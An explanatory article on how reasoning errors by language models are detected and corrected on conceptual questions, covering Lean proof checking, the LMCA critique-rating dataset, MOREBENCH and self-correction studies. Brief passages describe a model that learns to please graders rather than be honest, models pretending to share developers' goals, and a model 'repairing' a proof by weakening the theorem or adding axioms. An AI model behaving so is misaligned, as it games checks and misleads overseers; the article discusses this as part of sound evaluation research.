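# How language models' reasoning errors are detected and corrected when no ground truth exists

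## What counts as an error when no answer can be checked

People use language models for many kinds of reasoning, from proving theorems and writing software to arguing about ethics, and that reasoning sometimes contains mistakes. Reliable methods exist for catching them in mathematics and programming. But nobody can look up, compute or test the answer to a question in moral philosophy, or to whether a planned AI system would behave safely, so people have to find mistakes in that reasoning some other way.

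A model writing a proof about ordinary numbers might show that *ab* = *ac* and conclude that *b* = *c*. This step is wrong because *a* could be zero, in which case *b* and *c* could be any numbers. If the model is writing in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, the step fails. *Theorem Proving in Lean* describes a standard under which every inference and every step of a calculation must be justified all the way down to axioms and basic rules. The rule for cancelling *a* requires a proof that *a* is not zero. The model has not given one, so Lean's kernel, a small program that only checks proofs, rejects the theorem without a mathematician having to read it.

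The same model might also argue that a training method yields honest models because a system rewarded for truthful answers to test questions also answered fresh test questions truthfully. This inference is wrong too. A system that had learned to give whatever answers its graders would mark as true would score just as well, and it would differ from an honest one only on questions the graders cannot check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) makes the same point about a similar case: researchers learn from such training only how a model behaves in the evaluation setting. No program flags this error, and the argument reads well enough that a tired reviewer may miss it.

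### Ground truth, and tasks that lack it

*Ground truth* is an answer that people know is right and can use to score an output. A *verifiable task* is one whose result someone can check reliably, for instance with a proof checker or a program's tests. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, since a checker can pass a proof that no human has seen. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists test pass rates, proof validity and simulator scores among the signals that such tasks provide.

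The term *conceptual question* comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a collection of arguments and critiques with expert ratings. A question is conceptual in their sense if it has two properties:

- no one has realistic access to a ground-truth answer, and no widely accepted method exists for resolving the question;
- people can nevertheless make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

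Their main examples of conceptual questions are ethics, free will and consciousness. A question can go unanswered for generations without being conceptual. They count the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as non-conceptual because mathematicians agree that a proof or a disproof would settle it.

A question can take deep thought to answer without being conceptual. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defines the related term "conceptual research" by how people can evaluate the work, not by the skills that went into producing it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside this definition because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Predictions about the distant future fall inside it because their true answers arrive too late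 for whoever must evaluate them now. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith observes that a forecaster's methods can at least be tested on shorter-run or older forecasts, whereas philosophical claims never get such feedback. Even if philosophers come to agree on a claim, it may still be false.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute classify tasks instead of questions, using a distinction from a 2024 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike (in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*). On a *crisp task*, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. According to *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), part of the difficulty is that an output can satisfy one part of an open-ended request and fail another, so a single pass-or-fail mark doesn't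 show what went wrong.

Fuzziness alone does little harm, because people can often judge things they can't easily define. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, and they judge ordinary writing fairly well. A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would help if their errors were random, but when they share a blind spot it mostly increases confidence in their judgement. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether.

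These distinctions are all matters of degree, and a single subject can contain both sorts of question. In voting theory, mathematicians can prove whether a set of axioms is inconsistent. But Cooper and colleagues point out that choosing which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, and so is deciding whether a formal definition captures what people mean by a fair outcome. Tasks that seem clear-cut can also require judgement. Red teaming, which means attacking a model to expose bad behaviour, produces code and logs that anyone can inspect, but Bowkis and colleagues note that red teamers must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did. Questions can also change category over time. Claims that a model might only pretend to share its developers' goals began as pure argument, and researchers can now test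 some of them.

The reference manual for Lean, a proof checker, warns that the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the user intended. If someone mistranslates a theorem into Lean, the system will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Reasoning in text, and what a score does to it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the question and everything it has written so far. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before answering. An early mistake can therefore affect everything that follows, though a model can also write "wait" and rework a step.

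Developers strengthen this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which turns a score into a change in the model. In the method of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning model R1, the model writes a group of outputs for the same question. Each output *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ and then an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

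Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the first stage of DeepSeek's work, on mathematics, code and logic, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and properly formatted. It did not depend on the reasoning, so a faulty argument that reached the right answer could still receive the full reward. For requests that no rule could check, DeepSeek used *reward models*, whose ratings serve as the training signal for another model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes rewards in general as proxies for ground-truth answers. On a conceptual question, developers have no ground-truth answer to compare the proxy with.

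### Six kinds of error

A reader can identify some reasoning errors without knowing the right answer. Pan and colleagues call output a "reasoning hallucination" when it looks valid and coherent but contains misapplied logic or unsupported inferences, even if the final answer is plausible. Six kinds of error are worth distinguishing, and the argument about honest models can contain all six.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
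|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | The conclusion does not follow from the premises | The system was truthful on the tests, so it will be truthful where nobody can check |
| False supporting claim | A premise or cited fact is untrue | "None of the test questions appeared in the training data," when some did |
| Contradiction | Two of the writer's claims cannot both be true | The writer assumes that the system cannot recognise a test, then explains an odd result by its having recognised one |
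| Missed objection | The writer leaves a serious objection unanswered | A system that had learned to please graders would get the same score |
| Irrelevance | A point has no bearing on the claim at issue | The system refuses to help with burglary, which the writer offers as evidence of honesty |
| Overconfidence | The writer's certainty exceeds what the reasons support | "This settles the matter," after one set of tests on one system |

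A contradiction is probably the easiest of these to establish, since a reader needs only to understand the words. It shows that at least one of the two claims is false, but not which one. A reader can often check supporting claims even when there is no way to check the conclusion. For example, someone can test a claim about whether the test questions were in the training data by searching for them.

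In logic, an argument is invalid if its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. By that standard, most arguments in philosophy or AI safety are invalid as written, because their authors leave premises unstated and offer support that falls short of proof. The useful criticism is that the premises support the conclusion much less than the writer supposes. This is a matter of degree, so borderline cases are hard to distinguish from overconfidence. Overconfidence is itself hard to establish without ground truth, because a researcher cannot check how many of the claims a model made with 90 per cent confidence were right. The researcher can only compare the stated confidence with the strength of the reasons, which someone has to judge.

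Whether an objection counts as missed depends on the argument's purpose. Cooper and colleagues imagine a critic who objects that utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges actions by the total well-being they produce, has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being. The objection is sensible unless the theory's defender has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases, in which case it hardly matters. In their example of an irrelevant objection, a writer argues that perfect memory makes AI agents *potentially* dangerous, and a critic replies by describing an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. The critic has refuted the claim that memory *necessarily* makes an agent dangerous, which the writer never made.

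Cooper and colleagues score a critique's accuracy separately from how much it weakens its target, because a critique can be entirely true without refuting anything, or decisive despite a wrong illustration. They also score clarity. Vagueness is not quite an error of reasoning, but a reader who cannot tell what a passage claims cannot establish any of the six charges against it.

### Disagreement is not an error

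The table has no row for "reached the wrong conclusion" because, on a conceptual question, calling a conclusion wrong only expresses disagreement until someone finds a fault in the reasoning. Neither defending nor rejecting utilitarianism is an error in itself, but a model could make all six errors while arguing for either position.

Cooper and colleagues build their project on the view that people can evaluate philosophical arguments with less contention than philosophical conclusions. They observe that few of the large debates in philosophy have ended, but that both sides often recognize the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. Carlsmith also finds a fair amount of consensus in philosophy about what counts as top-quality work and much less about the answers, but sees even the remaining disagreement about quality as a reason for pessimism.

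Rating a critique cannot always be separated from judging the contested question itself. If an argument rests entirely on the existence of God and a critic simply denies that God exists, anyone who rates the critique has to take a side on whether God exists. Thought experiments that appeal to intuition raise a milder version of this problem, because people who already accept a conclusion tend to share the intuitions that favour it.

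Checking an argument for errors also establishes less than checking a proof. A proof with no faulty step establishes its theorem, but two philosophical arguments can reach opposite conclusions without anyone having found a fault in either, so a model could avoid all six errors and still be wrong. Some questions may not even have a correct answer. Carlsmith asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that existing moral practice extends to the case in a single correct way. The six errors still count as errors in such cases, because a self-contradictory defence of experiments on pigs is a bad defence whether or not ethics has objective answers.

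### Detection, repair and acceptance

Correcting an error takes three steps. *Detection* is noticing that reasoning contains an error, and *repair* is revising the faulty reasoning. The third step is deciding whether to accept the revision, because it can be worse than the original.

Lean helps with all of them, though unequally. In the proof that cancelled *a*, it reports that the attempt failed, where it failed, and what remains to be proved. The model has to write the repair itself, perhaps by deriving from earlier assumptions that *a* is not zero. Lean checks each attempt, so the model can try a hundred repairs and lose only computing time on the ninety-nine that fail.

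The checker is most useful when it accepts a proof, provided that the user has set the theorem and the permitted axioms. Otherwise, a model could "repair" the proof by adding the assumption that *a* is not zero to the theorem, or by declaring the missing fact an axiom. For proofs from an untrusted source, Lean's developers recommend the tool comparator, which confirms that the theorem exactly matches the user's original statement and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

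Errors in the argument about honest models must be detected some other way. The model can reread its own text, or a second model can write a *critique*, which is an attempt to show what is wrong with an argument. Researchers can ask the same question in several wordings and look for contradictions among the answers. A human expert can also read the argument. Any of these methods can miss the bad "therefore" or raise a *false alarm*, which means marking sound reasoning as faulty.

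Repair needs no special substitute for ground truth, since a model can always write another version, but the quality of the repair depends heavily on what the detector reported. If the detector reports that "the tests covered only questions that the graders could check", the model can narrow its conclusion or look for other evidence, whereas "unconvincing" gives it almost no information about what to fix.

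Acceptance is by far the hardest step to replace. A *model judge* (a language model that rates or compares outputs), a vote among several models, or a human reviewer could decide between the old version and the new one. But each of these is a fallible judgement on the same kind of question that produced the error, and a reviewer who missed a mistake in the first draft because of a blind spot may well approve a better-written second draft that repeats it. In the experimental sciences, experiments eventually help correct such mistakes. Physicists were slow to give up the aether, but they did so after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. To learn from experience whether an argument for an advanced AI system's honesty was sound, somebody would have to deploy the system, and a mistake in the argument could lead to harm before anyone caught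 it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment research cannot rely on iteration to correct its errors of judgement.

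## Scoring arguments when conclusions cannot be checked

Testing whether a model can catch mistakes in philosophical reasoning requires examples that somebody has already judged. Cooper and colleagues collected a set of rated arguments called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each entry contains a position (anything from a single claim to a long essay), a critique of it, and ratings of the critique by one or more human experts. A model reads the position and rates the critique, and researchers measure how far its rating is from the experts'.

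The designers' central idea is that people agree more about arguments than about conclusions. They also expect raters to agree more when a critique is shown next to the text it attacks, because raters then know which claims the critic has to weaken. They expect the same when raters judge particular qualities as well as giving an overall mark.

The positions come from sources including books, blogs, magazines, online forums and students' philosophy coursework, and cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers chose many of these because their best model judges disagreed about them, so the collection is harder than a random sample. An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position and critique.

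Two versions of LMCA are in circulation. The LMCA paper, dated September 2025 but not posted online until July 2026, describes 442 positions, 951 rated critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2026 release, which has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The rubric and the detailed tests of human agreement below come from the LMCA paper.

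### Seven ratings for each critique

Experts give each critique seven numbers between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
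| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one problem |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

A high score for dead weight is bad, while a high score for "single issue" is neither good nor bad. To get the overall rating, experts multiply strength by centrality, then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation written in confused, error-filled prose might get an overall rating of only 0.5.

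Multiplying centrality by strength makes sense because both measure a proportional loss of confidence. Suppose someone argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true. Z then has a 75 per cent chance. If X were false, Z would drop to 50 per cent, a loss of one third, so a critique aimed only at X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1 and the position loses 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 of its credibility. If it halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. Working through the probabilities gives the same answer, because X now has a 25 per cent chance and Z has 62.5 per cent, which is one sixth less than 75.

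Using the product of centrality and strength also avoids an ambiguity about which claim a critique attacks. For example, someone defends approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, and a critic replies that it fails an extremely important criterion. Suppose it does fail the criterion, but the criterion hardly matters. One rater may think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting meets the *important* criteria, and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another may think the target is only the claim that it meets *this* criterion, and give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. The product is 0.1 in both cases. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they don't try to settle disagreements about either number alone, and they score models only on the product.

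Several rules keep critics from earning credit for easy objections. An appeal to what most philosophers think has a strength of zero. A complaint that the position "does not justify its claims" usually does too, unless the critic identifies a specific flaw. Raters also give no credit for a point that is already "priced in", meaning one that anyone who held the position would obviously know, such as the bare observation that a policy could have downsides. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest.

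### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One LMCA position is an attempt to refute Hume's Law, the thesis that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", or a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look factual. One is about what somebody believes, and the other is about how accurate her beliefs are.

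In the weaker of two critiques, the critic objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts each gave this critique 1 for centrality and 1 for clarity, but they gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength and 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The objection is weak because premise 1 only reports a belief. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept the premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

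The stronger critique targets premise 2. For the argument to work, that premise must imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a moral claim, so the argument has a moral premise after all. The same experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the *weak* critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall. In its written reasoning, the model noted that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive", which should have led it to give the critique a low score, but went on to claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. They report that putting worked examples in the prompt prevents some of these failures.

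The experts agreed about these critiques even though philosophers still disagree about the thesis. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the logician Gillian Russell calls the thesis controversial and lists writers who have defended some form of it and writers who have rejected some form of it, with Arthur Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe on both lists.

Specialists are also still working out where arguments of this type go wrong. In the abstract of a conference talk, the philosopher Charles Pigden (2026) discusses a similar argument that uses truth to get from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. He thinks that if truth is "transparent", so that calling a statement true amounts to asserting it, the argument is valid but the "ought" in its premises is *used* as well as mentioned. If truth is not transparent, the argument is valid only with an extra premise that itself contains an "ought". The transparent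 theory could perhaps support a better version of the weak critique, since the quoted "ought" helps support the conclusion once premise 2 is in place. But the critic in LMCA didn't mention premise 2 or offer any theory of truth, and raters are supposed to read critiques fairly literally.

### From ratings to a score

The paper's main measure of a model is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It compares the model's overall ratings with an expert's for every pair of critiques of the same position. If the expert gave critique *i* a higher rating than critique *j*, written *r*ᵢ > *r*ⱼ, the model's loss on that pair is:

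- 0 if it also rated *i* higher;
- *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ if it rated *j* higher;
- (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) / 2 if it rated them equally.

The researchers average the losses over all the pairs for a position, and then over positions. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model puts the first two in the wrong order, for a loss of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It orders the other two pairs correctly, so its error is (0.4 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. Reversing the entire order would have given an error of (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.53. Over the whole dataset, random ratings produce an error of 0.173, and the best model in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5, had 0.080.

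The weighting means that a model loses little by reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43, a difference that may well be noise. Using rankings also avoids the advantage that squared error gives to ratings closer to the middle of the scale. If every expert rating were either 0 or 1, a model that was right 80 per cent of the time could cut its mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.16 by answering 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1. However, the ranking error ignores absolute quality. A model that gave the three critiques above ratings of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would have a perfect score, even though one of them is nearly worthless. The ranking error also excludes positions with only one critique.

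Cooper and colleagues therefore use a second measure, which compares the ratings directly. With Δ for the absolute difference between two people's ratings, or between a person's and a model's, it is:

0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

If the human rater scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, only the clarity and overall ratings count, each with a weight of one half, because the other ratings mean little when a critique is unintelligible. On the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, the distance between Claude Opus 4's ratings and those of Emery Cooper, the paper's first author, is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. The distance between Cooper's ratings and those of Chi Nguyen, who rated the critique slightly higher, is 0.045.

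Scores for the August 2026 release use a different scale. According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher numbers are now better, and converting an error of 0.080 into a score out of 100 requires the original ratings.

### How closely the experts agreed

To check the human ratings, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate each of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden rated the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at first. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, though the others usually did.

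The raters then spent 7 to 8 hours in two meetings, and some further time in writing, discussing their differences. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the critique or the position, and never just because other people disagreed. The researchers used the second measure to calculate how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average:

| | Whole test set | Critiques that everyone rated |
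|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The figures after discussion are less impressive than they look, because each expert helped to produce the average and had just spent hours talking to the others. The figures before discussion are better evidence, although they also use the later average as the standard. A larger comparison does not use the average. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, whereas GPT-5's differed by 0.208. On smaller sets, Kastner and Nguyen differed from Cooper by 0.159 and 0.151, and GPT-5 again differed by more than 0.20. The experts therefore agreed with one another better than the best model agreed with them, but the difference between two experts was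 still well above zero.

A good deal of the improvement came from rating more carefully. Before hearing her colleagues' views at the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings on the test set, and she could consult the best model judges' verdicts as she did so. Her average distance from the group's eventual view fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She felt that rechecking had helped much more than seeing the models' verdicts.

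Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different views of how much detail a critic must supply to refute something. Language models sometimes wrote critiques that made a correct point and then gave an example suggesting the model had not understood it, and raters disagreed about how much credit the point deserved. Discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Raters who held opposite views about one critique's conclusion came to agree closely on the critique's strength. This is what we would expect if the project's central idea is right, but it is a single case.

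Three large disagreements survived. In one, the raters went on finding each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique concerned an argument that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed over how compelling the thought experiment was.

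The last case was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides this choice, so the raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken the objection into account. Their overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

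### Doubts about the ratings

Almost all of LMCA reflects one person's judgement. Cooper rated 946 of the paper's 951 critiques and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the August release. That release has 2,140 ratings, so more than half of its critiques must have only one. The researchers cite the evidence of agreement above, which is a fair answer to the worry that Cooper's standards are eccentric but doesn't show that her individual ratings are precise. On the 52-critique test, even a judge that exactly reproduced the group's final average would have been 0.126 away from Cooper's first ratings. GPT-5 was 0.206 away from them, so a substantial part of its apparent error may have come from error in her ratings. Because of these results, the researchers planned to have more critiques rated twice.

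The other raters offer less protection against a mistake that they all share. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner belong to the same team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one of the positions they rated is a blog post by Oesterheld. Their common training can affect their ratings. For example, one position compares selecting a deaf embryo during IVF with deafening a newborn baby, and the critic relies on "person-affecting" views, which hold that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone in particular. Many people find these views appealing at first, but philosophers have raised well-known problems for them. A rater who knows the problems has to decide whether to count them against the critique, and raters who have read the same literature may well decide alike. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results, but no outside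 panel has rated the same critiques, so how much this matters is unknown.

A model could also score well on LMCA by recognising from the writing style who wrote each critique, because critiques by models are disproportionately weak and the long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. The human raters didn't see the source of a critique either, but they could often guess it.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* partly tests this objection. The researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on some of the expert ratings and tested it on critiques it had not seen, both in their original wording and rewritten. Rewriting barely changed the ratings, with or without the training, and the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one. The results were less clear when the critiques were translated into Mandarin, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained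 one in two of the five ways of dividing the data. Before training, the model seemed to favour prose like its own. In one of the test sets, it gave 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, compared with 10 per cent of the human-written critiques rated that low. Some of that gap may arise because LMCA's creators had selected some model-written critiques that judges were likely to overrate.

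These results count against the simplest version of the objection, that models merely memorise the wording of good and bad critiques. The researchers acknowledge that a cue that survives rewriting could still be helping the models. The test also doesn't address bias in the experts' ratings, which would arise if they marked down critiques for sounding like a chatbot. Detecting that bias would require having the experts rate the rewritten versions.

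Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on the August release, not 100. They base this ceiling on how well the experts agree with one another. A correlation of 0.85 leaves roughly 28 per cent of the variation in the ratings unexplained, and a model that scored much above 85 would probably have learned to predict the raters' quirks. The best models of August 2026 were still well below the ceiling. The ceiling accounts only for disagreements among the experts, so an error they all shared would count as the right answer.

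### Moral reasoning scored against a checklist

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a test that uses a different method and a broader group of experts. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. They came from ten countries, though more than four fifths were from the United States, Britain and Canada. The dilemmas range from whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend has cooked to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

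Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in all. Each criterion covers one thing that a response should do or avoid, such as identifying a relevant consideration or explaining how two considerations bear on each other. Its author gives it a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviews every list and can add or edit criteria. A model judge then determines which criteria a response meets. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0.

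Breaking the judgement into small pieces makes it easier for people to agree. Two experts who independently marked the same responses had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure covers only whether a response meets a given criterion, not whether the criteria are the right ones, which is a more philosophical question. The reviewers who checked the criteria were reading a colleague's finished list, so their approval is weaker evidence than LMCA's blind ratings.

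The researchers tested whether the criteria favour one answer to a dilemma over another. For 30 dilemmas, a group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a different group did so for an alternative one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.56). With so few cases, a small bias could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. LMCA has no equivalent experiment in which the same raters assess equally good critiques from opposite sides.

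A checklist also tends to reward length, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. *MOREBENCH* therefore includes a second score that adjusts for length by multiplying a model's average score by 1,000 and dividing by the average number of characters in its responses. That correction penalises a necessary explanation as heavily as padding. LMCA's raters have more discretion, since they don't count an extra sentence of explanation as dead weight by default. They can give full credit to an objection nobody anticipated, which would usually earn nothing on a checklist that experts wrote in advance.

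## Models checking their own reasoning

The cheapest way to look for mistakes in a model's argument is to give the argument back to the model that wrote it. *Intrinsic self-correction* means that a model revises its own answer with no outside information about whether it was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, introduced the term and tested a procedure with three steps:

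1. The model answers a question.
2. The researchers show the model its answer and ask for feedback, for instance with an instruction to "report any serious problems you find".
3. The model answers the question again with its own feedback in view.

Researchers can repeat the last two steps or merge them into a single request to reconsider. Either way, the model alone detects errors, repairs them and accepts the result, because its last output counts as its answer.

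Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one in the first place. One possible reason is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Someone who can't solve an equation may still be able to confirm that 3 is a solution by substituting it. Another is that a model can see the whole answer when reviewing it, whereas it wrote the first line before the rest existed. But neither advantage guarantees that the second answer will be better than the first.

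### When a second look pays

Suppose that a share *a* of a model's first answers are right. On review, the model raises false alarms that spoil a share *f* of these. It detects a share *d* of the wrong answers, and it repairs a share *r* of the ones it detects. The share of right answers after the review is then:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly (*a* = 0.7). When it checks its answers, it spoils 10% of the right ones (*f* = 0.1), detects half of the wrong ones (*d* = 0.5) and corrects 40% of those it detects (*r* = 0.4). It keeps 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and gains 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, so checking lowers its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.69.

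Review helps only when *a* is below *dr*/(*dr* + *f*), which is two thirds in this example. The more accurate the first answers are, the lower the false alarm rate must be for review to help. If 95 per cent of them are right and *dr* is still 0.2, review lowers accuracy if it spoils more than about 1 per cent of the right answers.

On a conceptual question, nobody can observe these rates directly, because each depends on knowing which answers were right. An observer can only see how often the model changes its answer. If the model in the example replaces every answer it objects to, it changes 22 answers in every 100: 7 from right to wrong, 6 from wrong to right and 9 from one wrong answer to another. This lowers accuracy by one point, but the observer would see the same 22 changes if 6 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, which would raise accuracy by one point. Experts could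 rate each argument before and after revision, much as they rate critiques in LMCA, but noise in their ratings could easily hide a difference of one or two points.

### Errors that models could repair but not find

Some early papers reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that these experiments had used an answer key to stop the process as soon as the model's answer was right. Right answers were therefore never revised, which makes *f* zero, so accuracy could not fall. With the key, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1 per cent after one round of review and was 41.8 after two. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so a request to reconsider may have led the model to switch to one of them. The stronger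 GPT-4 lost less accuracy, but on a sample of school maths problems it still fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two.

Another reported gain from self-correction came from the wording of the prompts. In a writing task with set constraints, the request for feedback explained the requirements more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the requirements in the original request, the initial score rose from 53.0 to 81.8, and self-correction then reduced it to 75.1.

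In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested detection and repair separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded where the first mistake, if any, was in each. In one solution, the model drops "hypochlorite" partway through sorting four words but restores it in the final answer, which is therefore right. For most of the tasks, people without special training marked the mistakes and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9 per cent of the time.

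The model was much better at repairing errors than at detecting them. When the researchers gave it the location of the first mistake, it could go back to that step and continue differently, and accuracy rose on all five tasks. The weak point was therefore *d*, the share of errors detected.

More thorough checking didn't solve the problem. Models became worse at recognising solutions that contained no mistake when they judged each step separately, especially if they reasoned about each step first. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If a checker wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will find fault with about 40 per cent of sound ten-step arguments.

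These results come from models that developers have long since replaced, but the weakness persisted for a time. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the mistake in a student's solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

### What newer models gain from review

Self-correction looked better in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on five newer models and found an average improvement on every test it used. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems (SAT), which ask for a set of true-or-false values that makes a logical formula true. Finding such values can be extremely hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula.

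The table shows some of the results converted into the rates in the formula. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) tests expert knowledge. The figures for both come from multiple-choice questions.

| Model and test | Right at first (*a*) | Right answers spoiled (*f*) | Wrong answers repaired (*dr*) | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
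| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |

On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about a sixth of its wrong answers. Its accuracy rose slightly, by a margin that could be chance, only because two thirds of its initial answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started with 70 per cent right would have ended with 56 per cent. A model that knew more of the answers would probably change fewer of them to wrong ones, though, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did on the puzzles.

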